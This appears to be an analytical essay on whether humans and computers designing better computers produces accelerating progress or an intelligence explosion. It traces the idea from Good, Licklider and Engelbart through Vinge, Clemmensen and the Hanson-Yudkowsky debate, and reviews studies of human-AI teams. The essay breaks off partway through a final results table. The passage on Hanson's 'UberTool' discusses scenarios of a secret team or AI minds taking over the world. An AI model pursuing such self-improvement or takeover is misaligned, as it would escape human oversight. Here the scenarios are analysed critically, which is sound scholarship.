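# Humans and computers designing better computers: the argument for accelerating progress, and where it fails

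## The argument in four premises

Engineers use computers to design more powerful computers, then use those to design the next ones. Some people argue that if better computers help people design better computers, progress should keep accelerating, and the computer's share of the work should grow until the human share no longer matters.

The loop already exists at the chipmaker Intel, as the writer Ramez Naam describes in a passage quoted in Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* (2020). Large teams of people and computers work there on the next microprocessors. Faster chips make the design computers more powerful, which lets Intel run finer simulations and hand its software more of the work that the hundreds of engineers on each chip would otherwise do. Engineers use this computer-aided design (CAD) software to lay out a product, simulate it and check it for faults before anyone makes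 it. Vinding argues that superhuman abilities already play a large part in building machines with superhuman abilities, and that the result has been continued growth rather than an abrupt explosion. The dispute is therefore about how the loop affects the pace of progress and what happens to the people in it.

A human-computer unit is one or more people plus the computers they work with, counted as a single designer because they do the designing together. The computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out to improve something very similar, a trained person along with that person's tools, language and methods. In the mailing-list post *Re: What is Intelligence?*, Dan Clemmensen (1996) wrote of a "human/computer joint entity". If we count the people and computers as one designer, we can observe what a unit produces, and how long it takes, without first settling how much of the credit belongs to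 the machine.

In the loop, one computer is "stronger" than another if designers get more done with it, whether because of faster hardware or better software. A phone chip that runs cooler is a better product, but it may not help people design chips.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improved system helps to make the next improvement. People who study the subject often use the term for more than a program that rewrites its own code without help, which is what the phrase suggests. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on such loops, applies it to cases ranging from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fade. The Intel design office already counts under that usage. An intelligence explosion is much more specific, and the term comes from an argument that has a different starting point.

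### Good's machine and the human-computer unit

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine ability that leaves human intelligence far behind. He also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make.

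Much of this argument follows from Good's definition of the machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good does not have to show separately that the machine would do it better than people. Good also does not have to show that people would stop designing machines, since nobody needs a designer who is worse at everything. But the definition does not support the word "unquestionably", because it does not establish how much better the new machine would be, how long the design would take, or whether the one after that would be harder to design.

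In the unit argument, a computer that only checks wiring faster than an engineer can is enough to start the loop, because the engineer does the rest. The computer doesn't have to outdo people at everything, or at design as a whole. Good also described such a division of labour, in which the machine is faster and more accurate at routine calculation and the person is more imaginative.

This weaker starting point makes it possible to test the argument against history. Good's explosion requires a machine that did not exist in 1965, so the record of computing up to then could not count against it. The unit's loop began when engineers first used one computer to help design another, so anyone can check its history. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) raised this objection in *Re: What is Intelligence?*, a reply to Clemmensen, arguing that half a century of computers had brought plenty of feedback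 while growth rates had stayed relatively steady. Anyone who expects the same loop to produce a takeoff later has to explain what will have changed.

### The premises

Set out in full, the unit argument has four premises.

1. Aid. With a stronger computer, the same people design better computers, or equally good ones sooner.
2. Return. The new computer goes back to the designers and raises their output again.
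3. Sustained gains. Later rounds do not become so hard or so slow that the speed-up dies out.
4. Displacement. The computer's share of the work grows until the human adds nothing that matters.

Computers do help engineers design computers, but it is easy to overestimate how much. A computer may halve the time an engineer spends on one stage without the chip being finished any sooner, because another stage was causing the delay. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about AI research in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*: an experiment may still have to wait for scarce computing time, a proposal may fail when tested, and faster work on one task does not show how much faster overall progress will be. The premise concerns the whole job of producing a computer, so evidence about single tasks only partly supports it.

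Aid compares two computers at one moment, so it would be true even if designers never got to use what they had designed, as when a firm sells every new machine and keeps its old ones. Return also requires that the new machine reach the designers and be better in a way they can use. This second requirement can fail without anyone noticing. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an AI system may improve on general tasks without improving at the research activities that constrain its own development.

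When both premises hold, there is feedback, because better computers make designers more productive and those designers then build better computers. This feedback alone does not imply that progress accelerates, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose a design team's first round takes two years, and each new computer is twice as powerful as the last and doubles the team's working speed. Aid and return then hold in every round by a wide margin. But the pace still depends on how much more work each new design takes than the one before it, which neither premise covers.

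If the work stays the same each round, the rounds last two years, one year, half a year, and so on. If the work doubles each round, the extra work cancels the extra speed and every round lasts two years. If the work triples each round, the rounds last two years, then three, then four and a half. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, even though the new computers help a great deal. The second round, for example, takes three years instead of the six it would have taken on the old machine.

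Sienicki and Sienicki write that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". They too separate three claims that people often conflate: that AI can assist research, that improvements in AI can reinforce that assistance, and that research can become autonomous enough to sustain recursive improvement. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two. The four premises also treat sustained gains separately, because improvements in AI can reinforce research in every round and still not keep up with the difficulty of the work.

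### What it means for progress to accelerate

Whether progress is slowing down in the tripling case depends on whether one measures the absolute or the percentage gain per year. If the first computer has a strength of 100, the team takes two years to reach 200, gaining 50 points a year. It then takes three years to reach 400, gaining about 67 points a year, and four and a half years to reach 800, gaining about 89 points a year. The team adds more points every year, but its percentage growth rate falls because each doubling takes longer.

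So "progress accelerates" has at least three meanings, and the argument sounds much the same whichever one its defender intends. The growth patterns in the table's last two rows come from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Every row starts from a capability of 100.

| Meaning | Pattern of growth | Capability reached |
|---|---|---|
| More improvement per year | 10% every month | 110, 121 and 133 after one, two and three months |
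| Rising percentage growth rate | 10% in the first month, then 20%, then 30% | 110, 132 and 172 after one, two and three months |
| Singular growth | Doublings that take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on | 200 after 2 years, 400 after 3, 800 after 3½, and every finite level before year 4 |

Ordinary exponential growth accelerates in the sense that each year adds more than the last, even though the growth rate stays the same. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow this way, because the same percentage of a larger sum is a larger amount. A defender who shows only that computing improves by more each year has therefore shown that it is growing as it long has.

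A rising percentage growth rate is a far stronger claim than a steady one. If capability grows by a steady 10% a month, it reaches about 3 times its starting level after a year. If the monthly rate instead climbs by ten percentage points every month, it reaches about 310 times. That would overturn most plans made at the beginning of the year, but capability would still be finite at every later date.

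Singular growth is growth that would pass every finite level before a fixed date if the model held without limit. In the table the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, so the total never exceeds four years. The pattern comes from a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI systems take over the labour behind faster chips and every doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. Taken literally, the model implies that the twentieth doubling takes two minutes and brings capability to about a million times the starting level. Hardly anyone expects that. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats such a model as one that might fit part of the path well but must break down before the fixed date, and even a partial fit could cover an enormous range of capability.

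The same paper shows that growth can fit one of the two stronger meanings without the other more often than economists' usual growth equations suggest. The difference depends on the generation time, which is the time needed to go once around the loop. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so growth cannot be singular however large the additions become. If the rounds shrink toward zero quickly enough, even a small fixed addition per round produces a singularity. Rising monthly growth rates are therefore not a sign that a singularity is coming.

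A single large speed-up is a separate case. Suppose that AI made research ten times as fast and then left it at that speed. Each year would bring a decade of progress, which could be dangerous in its own right, according to the paper. If progress was already exponential, its percentage growth rate would jump once and then stay constant. Progress would be faster than before, but it would not be accelerating in the sense of a rising percentage rate.

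Whether the growth rate of "capability" is rising can also depend on a choice of scale that nobody has argued for. Computer scientists often rate chess programs on the Elo scale, where scores have risen in a roughly straight line over the years. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same history is exponential if we measure strength by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Singular growth, in which a quantity passes every level by a certain date, depends less on the scale, because the quantity's logarithm also passes every level by that date. A physical measure such as operations per second avoids much of this problem for hardware, but the problem remains for anything like intelligence.

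### How much the premise of sustained gains has to deliver

Stronger senses of "accelerating" have stricter requirements. In the design team example, new computers double the team's speed in every round. For the team to add more capability each year than the year before, each design must take less than four times the work of the last. For its percentage growth rate to rise, each design must take less than twice the work of the last. Singular growth requires this too, and the rounds must keep getting shorter forever.

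That last requirement is the hardest to believe. If the work per design stays constant but no round can take less than three months, the team's successive doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later doubling also takes three months. Capability then grows 16-fold a year, an extremely fast but constant rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes an outcome like this as quite plausible, in which growth rates rise while machines take over the slow human steps and level off when the rounds can't get any shorter.

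The amount of aid matters as much as the difficulty of the work. Doubling a team's speed with every new computer is a generous assumption. If a computer twice as powerful makes designers only 20% faster, the growth rate rises only if each design takes less than 20% more work than the last. The premise of aid, as usually stated, requires only that the help be greater than zero. A defender of acceleration in one of the stronger senses has to say how much each computer speeds up the designers and how much more work each design takes, and show that speed grows more than work round after round.

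### Why displacement does not follow

Even if the premises of aid, return and sustained gains all hold and the unit's growth rate rises, it does not follow that the person in the unit is no longer needed. Those premises concern the unit's total output, and the person and the computer could divide the work in many ways to produce the same total.

The first three premises can be true while the fourth, displacement, is false. For example, an engineer might decide what the next computer should be good at, and a computer might search through possible designs. Each new computer searches better, so the human-computer unit finishes each round faster and its growth rate rises. But the engineer still sets the target and judges the result in every round, and without the engineer the search would have no target.

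To establish displacement, one would have to show that the loop runs about as well without people. A defender could point out that the engineer now supplies only an hour of thought for every thousand hours of computation, but a contribution that takes few hours may still be needed. Even reaching the crossover, the point after which computers contribute more to further improvement than people do, would not establish displacement, because someone who supplies a tenth of what drives progress still makes a difference. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, separated the crossover from displacement and treated the removal of the human partner as a choice that a superintelligent unit might or might not make later.

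The singular version of sustained gains comes closest to closing the gap. If the rounds shrink to minutes and then to seconds, no person can make a decision in each one, so people must either leave the inner loop or slow it down. They could still set its direction from outside, once a month or once a year, and that might matter a great deal. A defender who relies on this version must also accept the least plausible form of the premise.

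Computers could also take over all of the design work without progress speeding up. If each new design took five times the work of the last, then by the design team's arithmetic the rounds would last two years, five years, and twelve and a half years, and the team would gain less each year than it had the year before.

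## Early versions, from Engelbart to Clemmensen

The earliest writers on partnerships between people and computers relied on only some of the four premises. The argument made in 1960 used only the premise of aid. Two years later Engelbart added the premise of return, and he built a laboratory around it. In the 1990s Clemmensen made an argument that needs all four.

### Licklider's symbiosis

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a close partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers do the routine work. His evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours putting six sets of experimental results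 into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

Licklider admitted that one person was an inadequate sample. Even if his figure is right, a computer that did all the clerical work instantly would let a person get through at most a little under seven times as much work, because the other 15 per cent would take as long as before. After that, a faster computer would help only if it also contributed to the thinking. Licklider hoped for this too, and wanted computers to find flaws in a line of reasoning while a person was still working it out.

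Licklider's case has no feedback loop, because it doesn't depend on the partners designing better computers. He did expect machines to displace people, but through programs that could think on their own. Programs could already prove theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of high school students, and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

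He also described a less flattering way for people to remain in the system. Engineers had tried and failed to automate some large control systems completely, so the human operators mainly did the tasks that had proved infeasible to automate. A person in that position is needed only until someone automates those tasks too.

### Engelbart's bootstrapping

The return premise appears in Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report he wrote for the Air Force at the Stanford Research Institute. Engelbart listed four things that extend what people can do with their basic abilities: artifacts, including computers; language, meaning the concepts and symbols people think with; methodology, meaning how they organise their work; and training. The Doug Engelbart Institute explains his abbreviation for the whole system, H-LAM/T, as humans with the language, artifacts and methodology they are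 trained to use.

Engelbart treated them as one system because he expected any single improvement to set off a chain of others. His report shows how this might happen through a fictional demonstration by a user of the future. The imagined users get software that makes plans and definitions easy to revise, and find that planning deserves more of their time than before. They then start to label the links between their ideas more carefully, which takes extra work but lets the computer help in new ways. A better computer would therefore bring only part of its benefit at first, and the rest as people changed their habits.

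Engelbart planned to pursue the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He recommended starting with computer programming. Programmers who work better can write better tools for themselves, which makes the feedback loop unusually short. He called this bootstrapping, which he defined as feeding research results back to improve the means by which the researchers do their own work.

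Engelbart gave less support for the idea that gains would be sustained. He argued that dozens of disciplines could contribute improvements, and that progress could continue until all of them came to a standstill. This is a reason to think that the gains won't run out soon, but it doesn't imply that they will accelerate. He compared the gains he hoped for to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships. Those gains were enormous, but they took generations.

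Engelbart's argument does not depend on computers replacing people. At one point in the fictional demonstration, the computer is "in the executive seat" and asks the user questions to define a new concept. But the user chose to start the process and decides what to do with the definition. The imagined researchers call their computer the Clerk and consider it much less intelligent than any human assistant they would hire.

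### The laboratory and the UberTool

Engelbart began to receive money for a laboratory in 1963, and the laboratory followed his bootstrapping strategy over the next fifteen years, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute. The Computer History Museum says it had a staff of 50 at its peak. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (2002) describes bootstrapping as building a tool, testing it during the process of invention and then refining it, beginning with the staff's own equipment. Bootstrapping also gave Engelbart quick results to show the military agencies that paid for the work.

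The Online Archive of California credits Engelbart's team with the mouse, a one-handed keyboard, a full windowing system and on-line help, at a time when most programmers still used punched cards and never touched the computer itself. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

Forty years later the laboratory became a test case in an argument between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Their blog posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with tools in general, saying that one type "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. Aid can run in a circle, as when A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the circle is short and the aid is strong, the whole set may improve quickly for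 a while. Hanson thought these bursts usually ran out soon. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

He then imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to put a set of tools through such a burst in private. It would keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It would emerge from secrecy only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries and, in effect, take over the world. Hanson asked readers what would convince them, as venture capitalists, that this plan had even a tiny chance.

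Engelbart had come closer to carrying out such a plan than anyone else Hanson knew of, though he never suggested that his team might take over the world. He understood early that computers were especially good tools for improving tools, and he oversaw a skilled team on that basis for years. Hanson asked what odds it would have been reasonable to give the team.

Engelbart's team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. In *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson observed that its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and these usually build up across a large community of makers and users, so a team that works in private misses most of them.

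Yudkowsky thought that the loop had been too weak. Engelbart's tools helped with the visible parts of intellectual work, such as cutting and pasting text, but the hard part, having good ideas, went on in the brain, where software couldn't help. If Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was struggling with the typewriter, a gain he expected to be 20% would be 2%. And only part of any gain feeds back into the loop, because people can get faster at office work without getting better at inventing tools. Yudkowsky compared the loop to running an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, on its own code. The compiler might become 50% faster, but only once, because the extra speed doesn't help it find further improvements.

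Relying on outside progress weakens the loop further. If a laboratory produces 1% of the technical progress it uses, becoming 50% better at producing that share speeds up its overall progress by only half a per cent.

Both men explained the outcome partly by the laboratory's dependence on a much larger world, but they disagreed about whether an AI would be equally dependent. Hanson asked why a takeover by a small team of AI minds should seem reasonable if the UberTool story did not. Yudkowsky answered that a machine mind could take over more and more of the inventing that outside engineers did. Engelbart's tools could not do this, so the laboratory's outcome can't settle the disagreement.

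It does count against the more modest claim that a short loop and a talented team are enough for a small group to pull away from everyone else. Even that evidence is limited, because Hanson judged by the outcome without measuring how fast the team worked, and the loss of funding cut the attempt short. Engelbart's ideas also kept spreading after his team broke up. They influenced Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, whose work inspired Apple, and engineers later designed new computers using mice and windows. Return may have worked quite well for the industry as a whole. Yudkowsky called the result a broad, slow cascade that blended into ordinary economic growth.

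### Vinge's easier road

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030. He used "singularity" to mean a point past which existing models of the world stop working, which is different from singular growth. Most people who imagined superhuman intelligence were thinking of an AI project. Vinge thought that networks and better interfaces might also produce it, by making people and their computers superhuman together. He called this approach intelligence amplification.

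He thought it would very likely be much easier than pure AI. Human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems, so building on them should be easier than working out what people are and then making machines that are all of that. His proposed projects included human-computer teams at chess tournaments and decision-support software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving advice.

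As an example of how computers aid people, Vinge wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. If so, a human-computer unit had already passed an important test of superhuman ability by 1993, yet no runaway progress had followed. The loop requires the ability to design better workstations, which is evidently different from the ability to score well on tests.

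Vinge relied on a threshold for return and sustained gains. He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster, and he saw no reason why it would not include still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He also argued that if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work behind each generation of hardware, performance would level off, leaving the world with very powerful machines and no way to improve them further. Sustained gains would then fail because of the difficulty of design, rather than any physical limit on chips.

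Amplification does not require displacement, since the person becomes part of the superhuman unit. Vinge had hoped this would make it clearly safer than AI, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". By the time Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed his ideas on a mailing list, he also thought amplification might be slow to develop, though perhaps explosive once it happened. He ranked it only joint third among the likely outcomes. His second was that there would be no singularity, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software.

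### Clemmensen's one person and one computer

Clemmensen's version reaches the most ambitious conclusion with the most modest equipment. In Clemmensen (1996), *Paths to the Singularity*, a person supplies goals, pattern recognition and decisions, and a computer supplies storage, calculation and the presentation of data. A joystick, a microphone and an ordinary screen would probably be enough for the interface, but the software was missing. Clemmensen considered better programming tools the most cost-effective investment, because they would produce the first such system sooner and speed up its later improvement.

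Starting with a partnership was attractive mainly because it needed no breakthrough in understanding the mind. In another post that year, *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, Clemmensen argued that the computer would be the half that improved, because engineers understood computers but nobody understood human thought well enough to upgrade it. The unit would improve its computer, then use the improved computer to design a better one. Clemmensen called computer makers that designed new machines on their own machines "primitive precursors" of this unit. They had not set off a runaway because they weren't focused on improving themselves and because their people and computers were not tightly enough integrated.

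Clemmensen noted that computing capability had doubled about every 18 months for thirty years, and he took this as evidence that a long series of "big wins" was still to come. The record is a reason to expect more doublings, but his argument is open to Hanson's objection that the loop had long been running at a steady pace. The prediction of a runaway therefore depends on how much difference tighter integration would make, which we can't infer from the trend.

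Clemmensen expected the difference to be extreme. The first superintelligence would rewrite its software and make the best use of every computer on the internet within a few hours. But a person making one decision every ten seconds would make only about a thousand in three hours. Either a thousand human decisions are enough to guide the whole rewrite, or the computer has learned to do without them. Starting with a human partner let Clemmensen avoid the hard problems of AI, but if the computer no longer needs that partner, someone has to explain how it acquired the abilities the partner supplied.

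Clemmensen returned to the idea in May 1998 and explained why the change might be sudden. If existing hardware was good enough and only software was lacking, the first superintelligence could appear as soon as somebody wrote the software. A few days later, Clemmensen compared the internet's computing power to a liquid cooled below its freezing point but still unfrozen, and the missing program to the seed crystal that makes it freeze all at once.

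In that later post Clemmensen also conceded that assuming a single human and an instantaneous change was one choice among many. A workgroup at a laboratory, or even a mailing list, might start the process. The assumption of a sudden change had drawn criticism from the beginning. In September 1996 Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, objected in an exchange with Clemmensen that people seemed to imagine superintelligence appearing out of nowhere. Sandberg expected a succession of gradually better minds, from which people would learn about the dangers unless growth was very fast and uncontrolled.

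### Hanson's reply

Hanson first compared the unit with the world economy. People understand the basics of an economy and can improve it, he wrote, but good changes are hard to find and each usually helps only a little. Clemmensen objected that engineers understand computers far better than anyone understands an economy, and that good changes to computers had not been hard to find.

In his reply, Hanson accepted that capacity would probably keep doubling every 18 months, but he doubted that the rate depended much on how clever the researchers were. If more researchers would greatly speed up progress, he argued, firms would hire many more of them, and if intelligence mattered so much, firms would pay a higher premium for it. He said that there were plenty of good ideas and that the big expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out. How much of that work got done depended on the size of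 the world market for computers. He added that groups had already tried tightly integrated self-improvement with poor success, though he didn't name any.

The argument from hiring is weaker than it looks. A firm hires researchers until the next one would cost more than they would bring in. If rivals can copy a discovery, the firm will hire too few researchers, even when more would speed up the whole industry. The range of intelligence among human researchers may also be a poor guide to a unit that works differently.

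Hanson's point about grunge work weakens Clemmensen's version more, because a unit with brilliant ideas would still have to wait for the trials. But grunge work is also where a computer might help most. Licklider had found that clerical work filled most of his time, and he thought machines could do it better than people. A stronger computer shortens the trial if trying out an idea means running a simulation, but it may help very little if the trial requires building a factory or waiting for customers.

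Hanson expected artificial intelligences to improve their own hardware and software, and to raise the productivity of mental labour faster than had been possible before. He thought the result would be "just a faster growth rate", not a sudden burst of ever-faster growth.

### Adding up human and computer power

In the 1998 discussion, Hanson again objected that much faster computers had not brought much faster progress. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, suggested that the loop had not yet changed the pace of progress because there had been too little computer power to matter. He proposed comparing the total brainpower of humanity with the total power of its computers. If computing power kept growing, computers would make up most of the combined total within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might increase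 thousands, then millions, then billions of times.

Hanson called this a plausible way to think about growth. Even if total computer power was what mattered, and it kept growing at existing rates once it dominated the economy, Hanson estimated that it would double perhaps every two years. Hanson was not sure this was fast enough for the scenario Vinge had in mind.

Suppose, for illustration, that human power stays at 100, while computer power starts at 1 and doubles every two years.

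| Year | Computer power | Human share of the total | Growth of the total over the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 32 | 76% | 24% |
| 14 | 128 | 44% | 56% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 9% | 91% |
| 30 | 32,768 | 0.3% | almost 100% |

Finney's explanation works in this example. Computer power doubles steadily from the beginning, but the total barely moves for years, so a long record of slow growth would not rule out a dramatic change later. The percentage growth rate then rises for decades as computers make up more of the total. It levels off at a doubling every two years, or about 41% a year, just as the human share becomes negligible. That rate would transform any economy, but it is ordinary exponential growth.

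The example rests on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that human and computer power are interchangeable and can be added together, though a 0.3% human share might still be indispensable. The second is that computer power doubles every two years, however much of the design work computers do. Growth would keep accelerating after computers dominate only if they also shortened that doubling time.

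## Must the computer be better than humans at everything?

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Similarly, a computer is a Pareto improvement over humans if it is at least as good as they are at every relevant task and better at one or more, so being worse at even one task disqualifies it. Good's ultraintelligent machine meets this standard by definition.

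The claim that the loop needs a Pareto improvement could mean that the computer alone must match or beat people at every task, that a person and computer together must match or beat an unaided person at every task, or that each new computer must keep every ability of the last. A pocket calculator meets the second requirement but not the first, because it can't write a letter, but its owner can set it aside and write letters as well as before.

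### A computer that only does layout

Suppose an engineer takes 100 hours to design a computer: 50 for layout (deciding where the components and wires go), 40 for checking, and 10 for architecture (choosing the main parts and how they work together). A new computer does layout 100 times as fast but doesn't help with anything else. Layout now takes half an hour and the whole design takes 50.5 hours, so the engineer works almost twice as fast even though the computer helps with only half of the job.

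That is enough to start the loop, but later computers also need to speed up other tasks. A second computer that does layout 10,000 times as fast as the engineer saves less than another half-hour, because so little layout time remains. One that also does the checking ten times as fast reduces the total to 14.5 hours, even if it is no good at architecture.

The computer can raise output without being better than people at any task. Suppose it needs 60 hours for layout, ten more than the engineer, but runs unattended. The engineer can check one design and plan another in the meantime, so the unit finishes a design every 60 hours instead of every 100. But each design now takes 110 hours from start to finish, so this kind of help doesn't shorten the generation time.

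A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, applies similar reasoning to AI research. Researchers give a model whatever work it can usefully do, which helps them build the next model sooner, and then they give that model more work. This process can begin long before any model could do the research alone. The evidence at the time was anecdotal. Several researchers said that models made them more productive, and one put off coding tasks for six hours while ChatGPT was down.

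### The freedom to ignore the computer

A person can always ignore a computer, so it may seem that the computer could never make the unit worse than the person alone. This is a version of an old argument about free information. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that a person is "free to ignore the observation". I. J. Good published a concise proof of the argument in 1967.

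In the proof, people without advice pick the option with the best expected result. If they then get advice, they can still pick that option whatever the advice is, and sometimes the advice will lead them to a better one, so on average they do at least as well as before. Likewise, an engineer could throw away a bad layout from the computer and draw one by hand.

This guarantee holds only on average, so advice can still do harm in a particular case. It also assumes that getting and using advice takes no time, effort or money, and that people adjust their beliefs correctly in response. Wheeler adds that it can fail when other people react. In a game Wheeler takes from the economist Martin Osborne, both players earn 2 when neither knows the state of the world. If one player learns it and the other knows this, the other changes strategy, and the informed player earns at most 1.5. Promising to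 ignore the information wouldn't help unless the opponent believed the promise.

Even a rational worker may not protect the quality of the work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how often, if ever, to delegate a task to an AI and how carefully to verify the result. The worker weighs success against effort, but the employer may weigh them differently. A worker who saves a lot of effort by delegating carelessly may be better off while the employer gets worse designs.

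### Trust, checking and skill

Real users often can't ignore bad advice, because they don't know that it is bad. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% aided, even though they were free to search as they would have without the AI. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also pushed accuracy below its unaided level.

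These results refute the idea that the unit never does worse at anything, but they don't show that it does worse overall, because they concern cases where the AI was wrong. Sánchez also reports a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The overall result matters more for the loop, because a design team can accept missing a few faults it would have caught before if it catches many more in total, provided none of the missed faults ruins the chip.

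People can also trust a computer too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they also treated them as independent of what they already knew. Suppose a radiologist starts at even odds, sees a shadow on a scan and puts the chance of disease at 70%, and an AI gives 70% because of the same shadow. Counting these as two separate pieces of evidence would raise the estimate to about 84%, but it should stay at 70% because the AI has added no new evidence.

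Checking the computer's work also takes time. If the layouts in the example contained unfamiliar mistakes that added 50 hours of checking, the design would take 100.5 hours, slightly longer than without the computer. The engineer could go back to manual layout for the next design, but would already have lost time on this one.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared how people and AI agents carry out the same tasks. People who used AI for individual steps were 24.3% faster than people who worked without it, while those who handed over entire tasks were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to review and debug the results. They also tended to have less expertise, so checking may not account for the whole slowdown.

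More accurate computers reduce the time people spend checking their work, but slowly. In the mathematical model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), each tenfold fall in the AI's error rate saves the same number of minutes, until errors are so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile. If the fall from one error in ten to one in a hundred saves 23 minutes, the fall to one in a thousand saves another 23. Until checking stops being worthwhile, the finished work doesn't improve, because the worker checks less as the AI becomes more accurate. Tools that make checking faster do improve the finished work.

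Slow checking can still be worthwhile when doing the work yourself would be much harder. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more concentrated effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the writer's reasoning. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), however, researchers used GPT-5.4 Pro to settle a question about AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. The question had been open for nearly 15 years. Reviewing the argument took longer than producing it with the model, mainly because the model left gaps and ambiguities. The researchers still considered this far less work than finding a proof from scratch.

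The freedom to refuse is also less useful if people forget how to work without the computer. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain the fall.

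A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before using AI, 39.5% while using it and 36.3% after they stopped. After adjustment for differences between patients, the first and last figures were about the same. The AI made no clear difference to experienced doctors at any stage.

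Studies of people who are still learning have also had mixed results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some of the 354 participants had an AI assistant for their first 12 fraction problems. Once it was removed, they did worse and gave up more readily than those who had worked unaided from the start. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises two other studies. In one, engineers who learned a new software library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. In the other, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. In both, people who used the AI to understand the material did better than those who had it do the work, though participants chose how to use it.

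A lost skill slows the loop only if the unit still needs it. An engineer can forget how to do layout without slowing the loop if the computer always does it well. But forgetting can slow the loop if the engineer needs that knowledge to notice when the computer has done layout badly.

### What experiments on people and AI have found

The largest body of evidence compares people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team used AI agents to find newer experiments with generative AI and extract the results. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 comparisons of people working with AI against people alone, from 420 papers. Only 171 comparisons also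 tested the AI alone.

The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | 2020–2023 experiments | Generative AI experiments, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit against the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Unit against the better of person and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

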